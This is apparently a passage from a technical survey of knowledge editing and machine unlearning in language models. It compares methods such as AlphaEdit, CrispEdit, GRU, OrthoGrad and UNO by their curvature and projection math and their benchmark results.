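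Liu, Liu and colleagues implemented the rule in three mathematically identical ways, and the results differed only because of rounding errors. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, recomputing the weights from W₀ each time gave 91.3 per cent success, the same as batch editing. Updating the weights step by step gave 88.2 per cent, and also updating the inverse matrix step by step gave 81.2 per cent.

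The equivalence is also exact only for a single layer, or for several layers with separate objectives. In MEMIT's usual procedure, changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so the sums in A and B go out of date. With this procedure and targets from the original model, success on Qwen3-8B was 89.7 per cent after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 92.1 per cent for batch editing. Recomputing each target on the current model raised success to 93.8 per cent. Targets from an edited model are apparently harmless as long as the weights stay close to the original. The dependence between layers lowers success by a few points at most here, far less than the faulty recursion did.

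Some losses remain even in the batch solution. On Qwen3-8B, its edit success fell from 97.6 per cent at 2,000 CounterFact edits to 91.3 per cent at 10,000, and its success on rephrasings fell from 53.1 to 49.0 per cent. Keys overlap more as their number grows, and least squares can only spread the resulting error across them.

The overlap is much worse when the keys do not come from distinct subjects. Liu, Liu and Li moved the edits from the subject's last token to the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with history-aware editing, success on Llama3-8B was 54.7 per cent after 300 edits (compared with 96.8 per cent for subject tokens) and zero after 2,000. Several edits to one subject cause the same problem because their keys are nearly identical. If two facts have exactly the same key but need different values, the best-fitting solution returns the average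 of the two values, which may express neither fact.

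## Edits confined to directions of low curvature

AlphaEdit restricts changes to a layer's outputs on reference text, though many of those changes may have little effect on later layers. An editing method that restricted only the changes that affect the model's predictions could have more room for new facts. CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues released in February 2026, tries to identify those changes with a second-order model of the damage an edit causes.

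### From a tolerance to a quadratic constraint

The engineer first picks a reference set, some text that stands in for the abilities worth keeping. If L_edit is the loss on the new facts and L_ref the loss on the reference set, the aim is to

minimise L_edit(θ) subject to |L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ₀)| ≤ ε,

where θ₀ is the original weights and ε a small tolerance. Training on both losses together would be slow, because the reference set is usually far larger than the set of edits.

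Ikram and colleagues replace the constraint with its second-order expansion. If θ₀ is a minimum of L_ref, the gradient there is zero, so the constraint on a change d = θ − θ₀ becomes ½dᵀHd ≤ ε, where H is the Hessian of L_ref at θ₀. The permitted changes form an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions of high curvature and very long in directions of low curvature.

Language models don't meet this condition, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the reference set only approximates the training data. The term g · d therefore remains. To get rid of it, Ikram and colleagues measure the change with a Bregman divergence. For one example with outputs f and loss ℓ, it is

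D = ℓ(f_θ) − ℓ(f_θ₀) − ∇ℓ(f_θ₀) · (f_θ − f_θ₀).

The last term subtracts the change in loss that a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs would predict. As a result, D and its gradient are both zero at θ₀, whether or not training has converged. The second derivatives of the network's outputs also drop out at θ₀, which leaves exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix:

D ≈ ½dᵀGd, with G the average of JᵀH_ℓJ.

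J contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and H_ℓ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

For cross-entropy loss, D equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, so the constraint limits changes to the model's predictions, whether or not they are correct. Along a direction where G is zero, these probabilities do not change to first order, so L_ref has no slope. Where G is small but not zero, L_ref can still have some slope.

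CrispEdit thus uses a second-order approximation of the loss but a first-order approximation of the network. It corrects the error in the earlier two-weight example, but it can't account for a nonlinear response in later layers.

### Deleting the sharp directions

For a single feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B, G would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries. K-FAC replaces it with two smaller matrices, A and S, which have 222 million entries between them. A is the average of aaᵀ over the layer's inputs a, and S is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g at its outputs. Each pair of an eigenvector of S and an eigenvector of A defines a direction whose curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.

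1. **Measure the curvature.** The engineer runs the reference text through the model, computes A and S for each layer to be edited, and puts their eigenvectors in the columns of U_in and U_out.
2. **Mark the sharp directions.** Starting with the sharpest, the engineer marks pairs until they hold a chosen share γ of the total curvature, such as 0.9.
3. **Rotate the gradient.** At each training step, the gradient Q of the edit loss becomes U_outᵀQU_in, which has one entry for each pair.
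4. **Delete and rotate back.** The engineer sets the marked entries to zero, multiplies by U_out on the left and U_inᵀ on the right, and updates the weights with the result.

The experiments use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately. If the rescaling happens after the projection, as the published algorithm suggests, the step can end up slightly outside the permitted subspace.

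In the sequential version, edits arrive in groups of 100. After each group, the engineer computes A and S for the new edits and averages them into the stored matrices, so later updates also avoid directions that earlier edits are sensitive to.

### Activation-based and curvature-based null spaces

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, CrispEdit's null space contains AlphaEdit's. Suppose a change Δ to the layer's matrix satisfies Δa = 0 for every reference input a. To first order, the model's outputs change by J_fΔa, where J_f contains the first derivatives of the later layers. Since Δa = 0, this change is zero, and so is dᵀGd. CrispEdit's null space can also contain changes that AlphaEdit's does not, because J_f can map a nonzero Δa to zero.

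For example, let A have eigenvalues 100 and 1, and let S have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. Multiplying each eigenvalue of A by each eigenvalue of S gives four curvatures of 1,000, 10, 10 and 0.1. To protect the common input direction, an activation-based projection has to delete both pairs that involve it, with curvatures 1,000 and 10. With γ = 0.9, CrispEdit deletes only the first, which holds 98 per cent of the total curvature. An edit can still change the layer's response to a common input, as long as the later layers hardly use the part that changes.

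The extra freedom weakens the guarantee. AlphaEdit's condition, Δa = 0, protects the outputs however large Δ is. If J_fΔa is zero but Δa is not, the outputs are protected only against small changes. For example, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs has zero curvature there, but a large enough shift activates it.

The proof concerns exact null spaces, but both editors use approximate ones with different cut-offs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's default cut-off removes only a few dozen of the 14,336 input directions in a layer of Llama-3-8B. Switching the projection off hardly changed the results over most of the range of penalty strengths they tried. An overly restrictive projection therefore can't explain AlphaEdit's practical weakness, and most of its protection seems to come from the penalty on the size of the update.

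Adding S to AlphaEdit or MEMIT would not help much, for a reason that Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, explain. These editors decide which values the matrix should return before they compute the update. If we minimise the K-FAC estimate of damage subject to ΔK = R, where K holds the new keys and R the required changes in value, the solution is

Δ = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA⁻¹.

S cancels, and for a single fact the result is ROME's formula. CrispEdit trains the weights directly on the new answers without fixing the values first, so S can influence which values the layer returns after training.

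### Exact curvature in a small network

Ikram and colleagues made the cleanest comparison on LeNet-5, an image network small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained it to 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while projecting the updates. They tried projections based on the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC and the activation matrix A, each with a wide range of cut-offs.

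The Hessian gave the best trade-off between the two tasks. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, so the second derivatives of the network's outputs mattered little here. Both versions of K-FAC matched the Gauss-Newton results reasonably well, while the activation matrix did clearly worse. The team recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25 per cent, so this experiment did not test whether a single measurement of curvature stays valid.

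### Language models tested by free generation

Many studies of editing test each word of an answer after giving the model the correct words before it. This can hide serious damage. After ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 facts from ZsRE, Llama-3-8B scored 99.1 per cent on such a test. When it had to write the answers itself, it scored 46.8 per cent with an instruction to answer the question, and 9.9 per cent with the question alone. It often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it.

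Ikram and colleagues therefore let the models generate up to 40 tokens and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded with the instruction after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in percentage points over five tests of general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and mathematics, with negative numbers indicating a gain.

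| | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8 (13.0) | 12.3 (24.5) | 23.3 (10.3) |
| Fine-tuning, activation-based projection | 16.6 (18.0) | 19.1 (23.3) | 13.6 (15.0) |
| Fine-tuning of one chosen layer | 69.5 (0.1) | 61.1 (1.8) | 50.4 (−0.5) |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 (17.7) | 74.9 (24.2) | 72.9 (8.4) |
| CrispEdit, batch | 80.5 (0.4) | 79.4 (0.8) | 77.0 (0.1) |
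| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 (0.7) | 66.5 (0.2) | 66.7 (1.3) |

The first row is CrispEdit without its projection, so the projection accounts for most of the preserved ability. The average loss is below 1 point for both versions of CrispEdit, which matches the headline claim. With 200 questions per task, the standard error of a score near 70 per cent is about 3 points, so a loss this small is hard to distinguish from zero.

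The comparison with activation-based projection is less convincing than it looks. On ZsRE and WikiBigEdit, that method did worse than no projection, which suggests that it had poor settings as well as the wrong geometry. AlphaEdit's losses may also come in large part from the faulty recursion in sequential editing, and the comparison omits the batch-equivalent rule that corrects it.

AlphaEdit also did better on some tests of the edits themselves. When given only the question, models edited with AlphaEdit answered correctly for 73.9 per cent of the WikiBigEdit edits, compared with 28.4 per cent for batch CrispEdit and 40.8 per cent for sequential CrispEdit. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 50.5 per cent and batch CrispEdit 38.4 per cent.

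Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer preserved general ability about as well as CrispEdit, without measuring curvature, but fewer of its edits succeeded. The gap widened at 10,000 ZsRE edits, where its success rate was 53.5 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for CrispEdit. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, 2026) reports much better results for single-layer fine-tuning, with 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion weights, without sacrificing general abilities.

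On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, CrispEdit lost 4 to 7 points on average, depending on the dataset and version. After 3,000 ZsRE edits in one batch, the instruction-following score fell from 48.3 to 32.8 per cent. The claim of a loss below 1 per cent therefore holds for Llama-3-8B but not for this model.

### The cut-off and repeated edits

The FisherEdit team object that a hard cut-off also deletes directions the edit needs. They did not run CrispEdit, but Ikram and colleagues' own results support the objection. On CounterFact, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered edit success from 79.4 to 51.6 per cent without improving the mathematics score. Lowering γ to 0.5 cut the mathematics score from 76.5 to 43.5 per cent and also reduced edit success.

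FisherEdit replaces the cut-off with a penalty on each weight's squared change, multiplied by an estimate of that weight's sensitivity. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it scored 75.7 per cent on neighbouring facts, compared with 72.2 per cent for a penalty that treats all weights equally. Both methods had the same edit success. Sensitivity information thus helps even when the estimate is crude. Yang and colleagues' estimate uses the empirical Fisher matrix instead of the true one and ignores all interactions between weights.

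Repeated edits make the approximation less reliable, because the permitted directions have low but nonzero curvature. If thirty rounds of editing each move the weights the same distance in the same direction, the total second-order damage is 900 times that of one round. The sequential experiments on language models also keep using reference-text matrices computed from the original weights, which can become outdated as the weights change.

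Thirty rounds of 100 edits did little measurable harm to Llama-3-8B. Making 10,000 edits in a single batch reduced general ability by 1.9 points, but that test provides little evidence about how errors build up over many rounds.

### Abilities and facts outside the reference set

Although the reference text came from Wikipedia, projection also helped preserve performance in mathematics. With only 50 samples, the mathematics score after 3,000 ZsRE edits was 74.0 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent without projection. The sharpest directions must therefore be largely the same for different kinds of text.

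Kwon and colleagues found that Wikipedia text gave much weaker protection in other editors. After 20,000 batch edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B solved 10.9 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. It solved 79.9 per cent when they replaced Wikipedia with text the model had generated, starting each passage from one random token. Programming ability also suffered badly, but Ikram and colleagues did not test it. Their mathematics results come from at most 10,000 edits, so CrispEdit might also need a broader reference set for larger numbers of edits.

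Neighbouring facts fared worse than general abilities, even at 3,000 edits. Llama-3-8B's score on CounterFact's questions about related subjects fell from 89.4 to 55.2 per cent with CrispEdit, to 69.1 with AlphaEdit and to 47.9 with fine-tuning without projection. The curvature constraint prevented only about 7 of the 41 points of loss caused by fine-tuning without projection.

Because an editor averages curvature over reference examples, it can preserve general ability and still damage particular facts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10,000 for one example and zero for the other 9,999, so its average curvature is 1. Another direction has a curvature of only 10 for every example, but its average is 10, so the editor treats it as more important. The first direction looks flat by comparison, even though a small step along it would ruin one fact.

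Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what these apparently flat directions contain by deleting the low-curvature components, as measured by K-FAC, from feed-forward matrices in three layers of OLMo-2 7B. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106 per cent of the original on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 per cent on factual recall and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78 per cent, while accuracy on common facts, such as countries' largest cities, hardly changed.

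Deleting these components is far more drastic than editing along them, which may be why CrispEdit barely affected mathematics. But the experiment shows that a direction with low average curvature can still be important. Adding more text to the reference set would not solve this problem for rare facts, because each fact's share of the average shrinks as the set grows.

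## Unlearning steps made orthogonal to retained data

Gradient-based unlearning moves the weights up the gradient of the loss on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting the text it should forget. On its own, this gradient ascent ruins the model. When Wang and colleagues used it without retained data to remove 5 per cent of the TOFU author profiles, the utility score of Llama2-7B fell from 0.63 to zero.

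Most methods therefore add a second term and minimise L_f + αL_r, where L_f is a loss that falls as the model forgets and L_r is the loss on the retain set. The two gradients often conflict, and Wang and colleagues note that the forgetting term tends to dominate. Projection removes the conflicting part of the forgetting step before updating the weights. Subtracting a task vector changes the weights in one large step, whereas a projected method takes many small steps and can recompute the retained gradients before each one.

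### What "first-order safe" promises

Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on retained example i, and let T be the subspace that these gradients span. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a step d leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged to first order exactly when d is orthogonal to T. They call such a step first-order safe. Among safe steps of a given length, the one along the projected forgetting gradient lowers L_f fastest.

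The promise covers each retained example separately, but only examples in the retain set, and only at the current weights. A second result limits the curvature term. If the retained gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, a safe step of size ρ raises the retained loss by at most

(K/2)ρ²‖Pg_f‖²,

where Pg_f is the projected forgetting gradient. Halving the step size divides this limit by four. Covering the same distance then takes twice as many steps, so the total limit falls by half.

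This benefit depends on recomputing the projection at each step. In the earlier example with L = x + 50y², ten steps of 0.01 along y raise the loss by 0.5. Projecting each step against the gradient at the current point keeps the total rise below 0.01, but the steps then advance only 0.029 along y instead of 0.1, because the projection removes more of each step as the slope along y grows.

Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, describe the limiting case of infinitely small steps. If the retained gradients are linearly independent, the weights that keep every retained loss at its original value form a smooth surface. A step orthogonal to these gradients is tangent to the surface, and infinitely small steps would never leave it, however curved it is, if the projection were recomputed at each one. So in principle, curvature doesn't rule out this kind of linear reasoning.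 In practice, an exact projection needs the gradient of every retained example at every step, which means storing 860 billion numbers for 10,000 images and a vision model with 86 million weights.

Zhou and colleagues' implementation enforces much less than their theorem requires. It takes one gradient averaged over a small batch of retained examples, adds it to a short list of protected directions and refreshes the list periodically. It projects only the gradients of the last few blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer. The retained loss is the divergence between the current and the original model's predictions. As in CrispEdit, this loss has zero gradient at the start, so it provides no direction to project out of the first step.

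As in CrispEdit, Adam's rescaling can undo part of the projection. Suppose the retained gradient is (1, 1) and the projected step is (1, −1). Adam divides each coordinate by √v, where v is a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient. If this shrinks the second coordinate tenfold, the step becomes (1, −0.1), and its inner product with the retained gradient is 0.9 instead of zero. Zhou and colleagues project in rescaled coordinates to avoid this problem. The right factor is v^(−1/4), which matches the geometry in their ablation study, but their algorithm specifies v^(−1/2). With that factor, the final Adam step generally still has a first-order effect on the retained loss.

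### Results with projected steps

Zhou and colleagues added the projection to eight unlearning methods and tested them on Llama 3 models of three sizes, with forget sets of three sizes from TOFU. They measured extraction strength, or how easily a model can reproduce a text, for both the retained and the forgotten texts. Projection improved the score on retained texts in 66 of the 72 combinations. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21. In 29 combinations, none of the four measures (retention, forgetting, privacy and general utility) got worse.

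The protection was far from complete. SimNPO is a strong unlearning method that lowers the probability of the forgotten answers. When it removed 10 per cent of the authors from the smallest model, extraction strength on the retained texts fell from 0.65 to 0.46 without projection and to 0.54 with it. Projection therefore prevented about two fifths of the damage to the texts that the guarantee covers. It also improved forgetting, from 0.18 to 0.11.

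The number of protected directions hardly mattered. In the smallest model, extraction strength on the forgotten texts was 0.12 with 1, 8 or 32 directions, and utility was 0.59 or 0.60. Most of the benefit in that test seems to come from avoiding one common direction rather than from protecting each example.

Projection can also preserve general knowledge by preventing much of the unlearning. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, which scored 44.5 per cent on questions about it and 58.5 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU. A weighted form of gradient ascent reduced both scores to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. With projection, MMLU recovered to 55.0 per cent, but the cybersecurity score also rose, to 38.2 per cent. Shared directions would help explain this result but can't fully explain it, because a simpler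 method with projection kept MMLU at 49.4 per cent while the cybersecurity score stayed at 23.8 per cent.

### Damage hidden in an average

Suppose two retained examples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their mean is (1, 0). A step of length s along the second axis is orthogonal to the mean, so the average loss does not change to first order. But the loss rises by s on the first example and falls by s on the second. The linear formula predicts both changes correctly; the mistake was to protect only the average when the aim was to protect both examples.

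OrthoGrad, a method by Shamsian and colleagues, protects each retained example in the current batch. It computes a separate gradient for each of these k examples, turns the gradients into k perpendicular unit vectors and subtracts the part of the forgetting gradient that lies along any of them. The full method also trains on the retained batch and restricts all changes to small LoRA matrices.

The test used Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recogniser that had to stop transcribing one speaker correctly. The table shows the percentage of words the model got wrong, averaged over five choices of speaker, with the standard deviation. A good method keeps this error low on the retained data and makes it high on the forgotten speaker.

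| | Other speakers (test set) | New recordings of the forgotten speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.1 ± 0.0 | 10.1 ± 6.4 |
| Projection against the average | 29.4 ± 14.1 | 64.3 ± 35.5 |
| Projection against each example | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 7.0 |
| Average, with LoRA | 41.2 ± 25.7 | 63.3 ± 35.4 |
| Each example, with LoRA | 16.4 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 24.0 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 14.0 ± 0.6 | 98.5 ± 3.3 |

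Without LoRA, per-example projection improved the average error on other speakers by less than 3 points. Its main benefit was consistency, since projection against the average worked for some speakers and failed badly for others, as expected if the hidden damage depends on how the individual gradients are arranged. With LoRA, the gap in average error grew to 25 points.

Per-example projection still depends on a suitable retain set. In another test, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had to forget randomly chosen training pictures, and the retain set came from ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Test accuracy fell from 82.0 to 68.4 per cent with OrthoGrad, only slightly better than the 67.0 per cent with a rival method that projects averaged gradients. Much of the drop probably came from training on the ImageNet pictures, since fine-tuning on them without unlearning lowered accuracy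 to 67.8 per cent.

It is unclear whether the advantage carries over to large language models. Zhou and colleagues left OrthoGrad out of their comparison because computing a separate gradient for each example takes too much memory and time at that scale. They found that one direction does about as well as 32, which is a reason to doubt that the advantage carries over, but all 32 directions came from averaged gradients.

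### Curvature in a single step

Wang and colleagues go beyond the linear approximation in analyzing their method, GRU, but they guarantee only that the loss on retained data will be no higher than it would be after the same step without projection.

The proof compares two bounds. The learning rate is η, the retained and unlearning gradients are g_r and g_u, and the angle between them is φ, which is more than 90 degrees when they conflict. Projection multiplies the length of the step by sin φ. K is an upper limit on curvature in any direction, and ℓ is a lower limit on the average curvature along the unprojected step. The second-order damage is at least (ℓ/2)η²‖g_u‖² without projection and at most (K/2)η²‖g_u‖² sin²φ with it. If ℓ ≥ K sin²φ, projection cannot increase this damage.

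This condition is hard to meet in a network with a few very sharp directions. If K is 100 times ℓ, sin φ must be at most 0.1, so the two gradients must be within about 6 degrees of exactly opposite. Projection then removes at least 99 per cent of the step's squared length, leaving little unlearning.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores the first-order damage that projection prevents. If we include it, the same two bounds guarantee an advantage whenever

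η ≤ 2‖g_r‖ |cos φ| / ((K sin²φ − ℓ)‖g_u‖).

A small enough learning rate therefore works even in a sharply curved landscape. But the limit on the learning rate is proportional to the length of the retained gradient, which training drives towards zero. The better the model already fits the retained data, the smaller the step must be for this argument to hold.

### Examples in flat regions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* that one step size cannot suit all the examples in a forget set. Examples that the model is unsure about have large gradients, so they dominate the average step, while those it classifies confidently have almost no gradient and lie in flat parts of their own loss landscapes. A step that suits the uncertain examples may move the weights out of these flat parts into steep ones, so the model forgets the confident examples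 too thoroughly.

This argument is about forgotten examples. Li and colleagues infer from the low curvature at the centre of a flat region that the step is large relative to the region, but they do not measure the region's width, and low curvature is just as compatible with a wide region. The mechanism is plausible, and it could also affect retained examples that the model classifies confidently.

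For example, a two-way classifier might have the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. At m = 10, the loss is 0.00005. If a step lowers the margin by 12, a first-order approximation using the gradient at the starting point predicts that the loss will increase by 0.0005. Adding the second-order term, which uses the Hessian at that point, raises the prediction to only 0.004, but the actual increase is 2.1.

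Per-example projection has another advantage besides the one in the (1, 1) and (1, −1) example. The loss is about 11,000 times as steep for an uncertain example with m = 0 as for the confident one, so the confident example hardly affects an averaged gradient. OrthoGrad rescales each protected direction to length 1, which protects the two examples equally. A step orthogonal to the confident example's gradient leaves that example's margin unchanged to first order, whatever the shape of the loss.

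### When every retained gradient is zero

Rescaling fails if a gradient is exactly zero. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) analyses this case by assuming that the original model is at a minimum where the loss on each example, forgotten or retained, has zero gradient, so curvature alone determines what happens.

Let w be the displacement from the minimum. Near it, each example's gradient is its Hessian times w. If the engineer descends on the retain set with weight 1 − α and ascends on the forget set with weight α, the average update is

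w_next = (I − η(1 − α)H_r + ηαH_f)w.

Retained curvature pulls the weights back to the minimum, and forget-set curvature pushes them away. In one direction with η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, if the forget-set curvature is 4 and the retained curvature is 1, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.15, so it grows about a thousandfold in 50 steps. If the retained curvature is 5 instead, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.95, and the model returns to where it started. Random variation between batches can drive the weights away even when the average update pulls them back.

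According to the theory, a model resists unlearning when the two sets share their sharp directions, because ascent and descent then largely cancel. Chang and Khanna call this alignment coherence. Their theory predicts that memorised examples are easier to forget, which they prove for a two-layer image network trained on a mixture of signal and noise. When the network has fitted an example through its individual noise, the example's sharp directions overlap little with those of other examples, but when it has learned a pattern that many examples share, removing one of them disturbs the rest. In their experiments on small networks, the boundary between returning to the minimum and leaving it matched the prediction.

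Leaving the minimum is a weak definition of success, however, because a model that diverges may also have lost the abilities it was meant to retain. The theory is also linear in w, so it can describe how a model starts to leave the minimum but not where it ends up. Even so, it shows that a linear account of the updates can include curvature if it linearises the gradient rather than the loss.

### Training the gradients to be orthogonal

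Projection accepts the two gradients as they are and corrects the step. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, instead move the weights to a place where the gradients conflict less. They minimise

L_r + β cos²φ,

where φ is again the angle between the retained and the forgetting gradients. The derivative of the second term contains the Hessians of both losses multiplied by vectors, which software can compute without storing either Hessian.

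They compared this with gradient surgery, a plain projection, on models that generate images. Their version of surgery works the opposite way from GRU, training on the retained data and removing the part of that step that lies along the forgetting gradient. The table shows the average time until the share of generated images that belonged to the forgotten class fell to 2 per cent on the first two datasets and 18 per cent on the third.

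| What the model had to forget | Surgery | Orthogonality term (UNO) | The two in alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 1 (MNIST) | 1.02 s | 0.055 s | 0.041 s |
| Male faces (CelebA) | not reached in 10.8 s | 0.53 s | 0.28 s |
| Golden retrievers (ImageNet) | 7.6 s | 6.4 s | 6.5 s |

On the first two datasets, unlearning with the orthogonality term was about twenty times as fast as with surgery, although each step took three to ten times as long. On ImageNet, where the model only had to replace golden retrievers with Labradors, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Image quality was similar for all three methods.

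Exact orthogonality does not explain the gain. On ImageNet, the cosine between the two gradients started at about 0.8 and fell during plain surgery as well, although nothing in that method rewards a lower cosine. After three steps of UNO, the orthogonality term had shrunk to about a hundredth of the retained loss, and the cosine then stopped falling before it reached zero. Mandal and Gottwald attribute the speed to the curvature information in the Hessian products. Their explanation fits these results, but they did not test a method with the same curvature information and no orthogonality term.

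Nor did orthogonality determine whether the knowledge was really gone. Mandal and Gottwald retrained the models on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and compared them with models that had never seen the forgotten class. For the digit 1, the unlearned models recovered less than a third as much as the untouched ones. For male faces they recovered more, by 33 per cent after surgery and 36 per cent after UNO, so these models had kept hidden traces of the class. (Each figure comes from a single run.)

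### Rounding the weights after unlearning

Engineers often round a finished model's weights to 4 or 8 bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can restore forgotten knowledge. With unlearning methods that also protect utility, models retained on average 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits.

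With Wang and colleagues' training settings, unlearning 5 per cent of TOFU takes about 35 steps in Llama2-7B at a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so no weight moves much further than 0.00035. If we assume that the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, 4-bit rounding allows 16 values about 0.013 apart, and unlearning would change the rounded value of fewer than 3 per cent of the weights. With 8 bits the spacing is 0.0008, and unlearning would change the rounded value of up to 45 per cent.

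This does not fully explain why the knowledge returns. The few weights that do switch move by a full 0.013, so on average the rounded models still differ by the intended amount, and a first-order calculation would predict that most of the unlearning survives. But 4-bit rounding also shifts a typical weight by about 0.004, roughly eleven times as far as the unlearning did. If the unlearned model sits on a narrow rise in the forget-set loss, this larger, nearly random shift can move it off that rise. Random-direction tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that the original knowledge lies in a much wider basin, so it can survive the same shift.

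Rounding can also raise the retained loss for the same reason. If the rounding errors are independent and the spacing is q, the second-order term predicts an average increase of q²/24 times the trace of the retained Hessian. If unlearning has increased this trace, the same rounding raises the retained loss more, even if unlearning itself did not raise it.

Larger unlearning steps would survive rounding better, but they would do more damage to the retained loss. Changing half of the 4-bit values in this example would require moving the weights about 19 times as far, which in the same direction would make the second-order damage about 360 times as large.

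### Adding up the influence of single examples

Some methods skip the gradual ascent and estimate directly how the weights would differ if the forget set had never been in the training data. They use influence functions, which predict that removing an example z moves the weights by

H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where H is the Hessian of the total training loss and ∇ℓ(z) is the example's gradient. To remove a group, the engineer adds up the predictions for its members. This assumes that the influences are additive.

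Additivity can fail even when the model is linear and the loss quadratic. Suppose a model has one weight w, two identical training examples that each contribute ½(w − 1)², and a small penalty of 0.05w². The best weight is 0.952. The influence function predicts that removing one example lowers the weight by 0.023, so removing both should lower it by 0.045. Removing both actually lowers it to zero, a drop 21 times as large as predicted. Removing only one example has little effect because the other still pulls the weight toward 1.

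The error comes from using the old Hessian, which still includes the curvature that the removed examples supplied. For a quadratic loss, the exact change is (H − H_G)⁻¹g_G, where H_G and g_G are the Hessian and gradient of the removed group. With one weight, the true change is H/(H − H_G) times the prediction. If the group supplies 10 per cent of the curvature, the estimate is about 10 per cent too small. In the example, the group supplies 95 per cent. Linear algebra gives the right answer here if the engineer uses the Hessian of the remaining data.

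Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that summed influence predictions correlated well with the true effects of removing groups but often had large errors in size. Summed influences may therefore be accurate enough to rank groups by importance but not to remove a group's effect from a model. Unlearning requests tend to involve groups whose effects are harder to predict. For instance, a TOFU author has twenty related questions and answers, which probably supply most of the curvature along the directions that encode that author.

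## Knowledge lost outside the unlearned material

Engineers usually check an unlearned model on its retain set and a few standard benchmarks, which cover a small part of the model's knowledge. Two studies from 2025 looked for damage that these checks miss. One searched for harmless questions that an unlearned model can no longer answer. The other measured how accuracy changes as questions become less related to the unlearned topic.

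### Searching for questions that fail

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer.

A language model wrote questions around keywords from the forget set to find knowledge lost near the unlearned material. If a text in that set explained which substances to mix for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The unlearned model's answers did not affect which questions were chosen.

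To look for lost knowledge further from the forget set, the team used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions. The second model earned the highest reward for a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish, plus a bonus for variety. The team kept only questions that earned the highest reward, then removed near-duplicates and anything the forget set covered.

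They tested four unlearning methods. LLMU and GAKL use gradient ascent, and NPOGD is a gentler related method that treats the text to be forgotten (the forget set) as a dispreferred answer. These three removed 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The fourth, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations on the forget set, and its developers had used it to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judge gave the lowest score, 1 out of 10, with the number of questions in brackets. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

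| | Nearby questions | Searched questions | MT-Bench, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 (161) | 89.4 (350) | 6.70, 5.08 | 53.5, 51.2 |
| GAKL | 75.2 (161) | 89.4 (350) | 6.70, 5.49 | 53.5, 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 (161) | 82.3 (300) | 6.70, 6.04 | 53.5, 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7 (105) | 98.7 (75) | 7.26, 6.96 | 58.5, 57.4 |

The original models got the lowest score on at most 1 per cent of the same questions.

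The headline figure of 98.7 per cent represents 74 of 75 questions. The model had already answered all 75 with gibberish during the search, so the figure mostly measures how reliably the model failed a second time, not how often it fails in ordinary use. The nearby questions are a fairer sample because Ko and colleagues did not select them for failure, but they still come from the region where damage is most likely.

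The search proves that severe failures exist in unexpected places. The GAKL model could not explain how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the NPOGD model could not explain how to catch a butterfly. The three methods used on Mistral led to failures on questions about cooking, history, mythology and entertainment, while the failures after RMU were on topics close to virology and vaccines.

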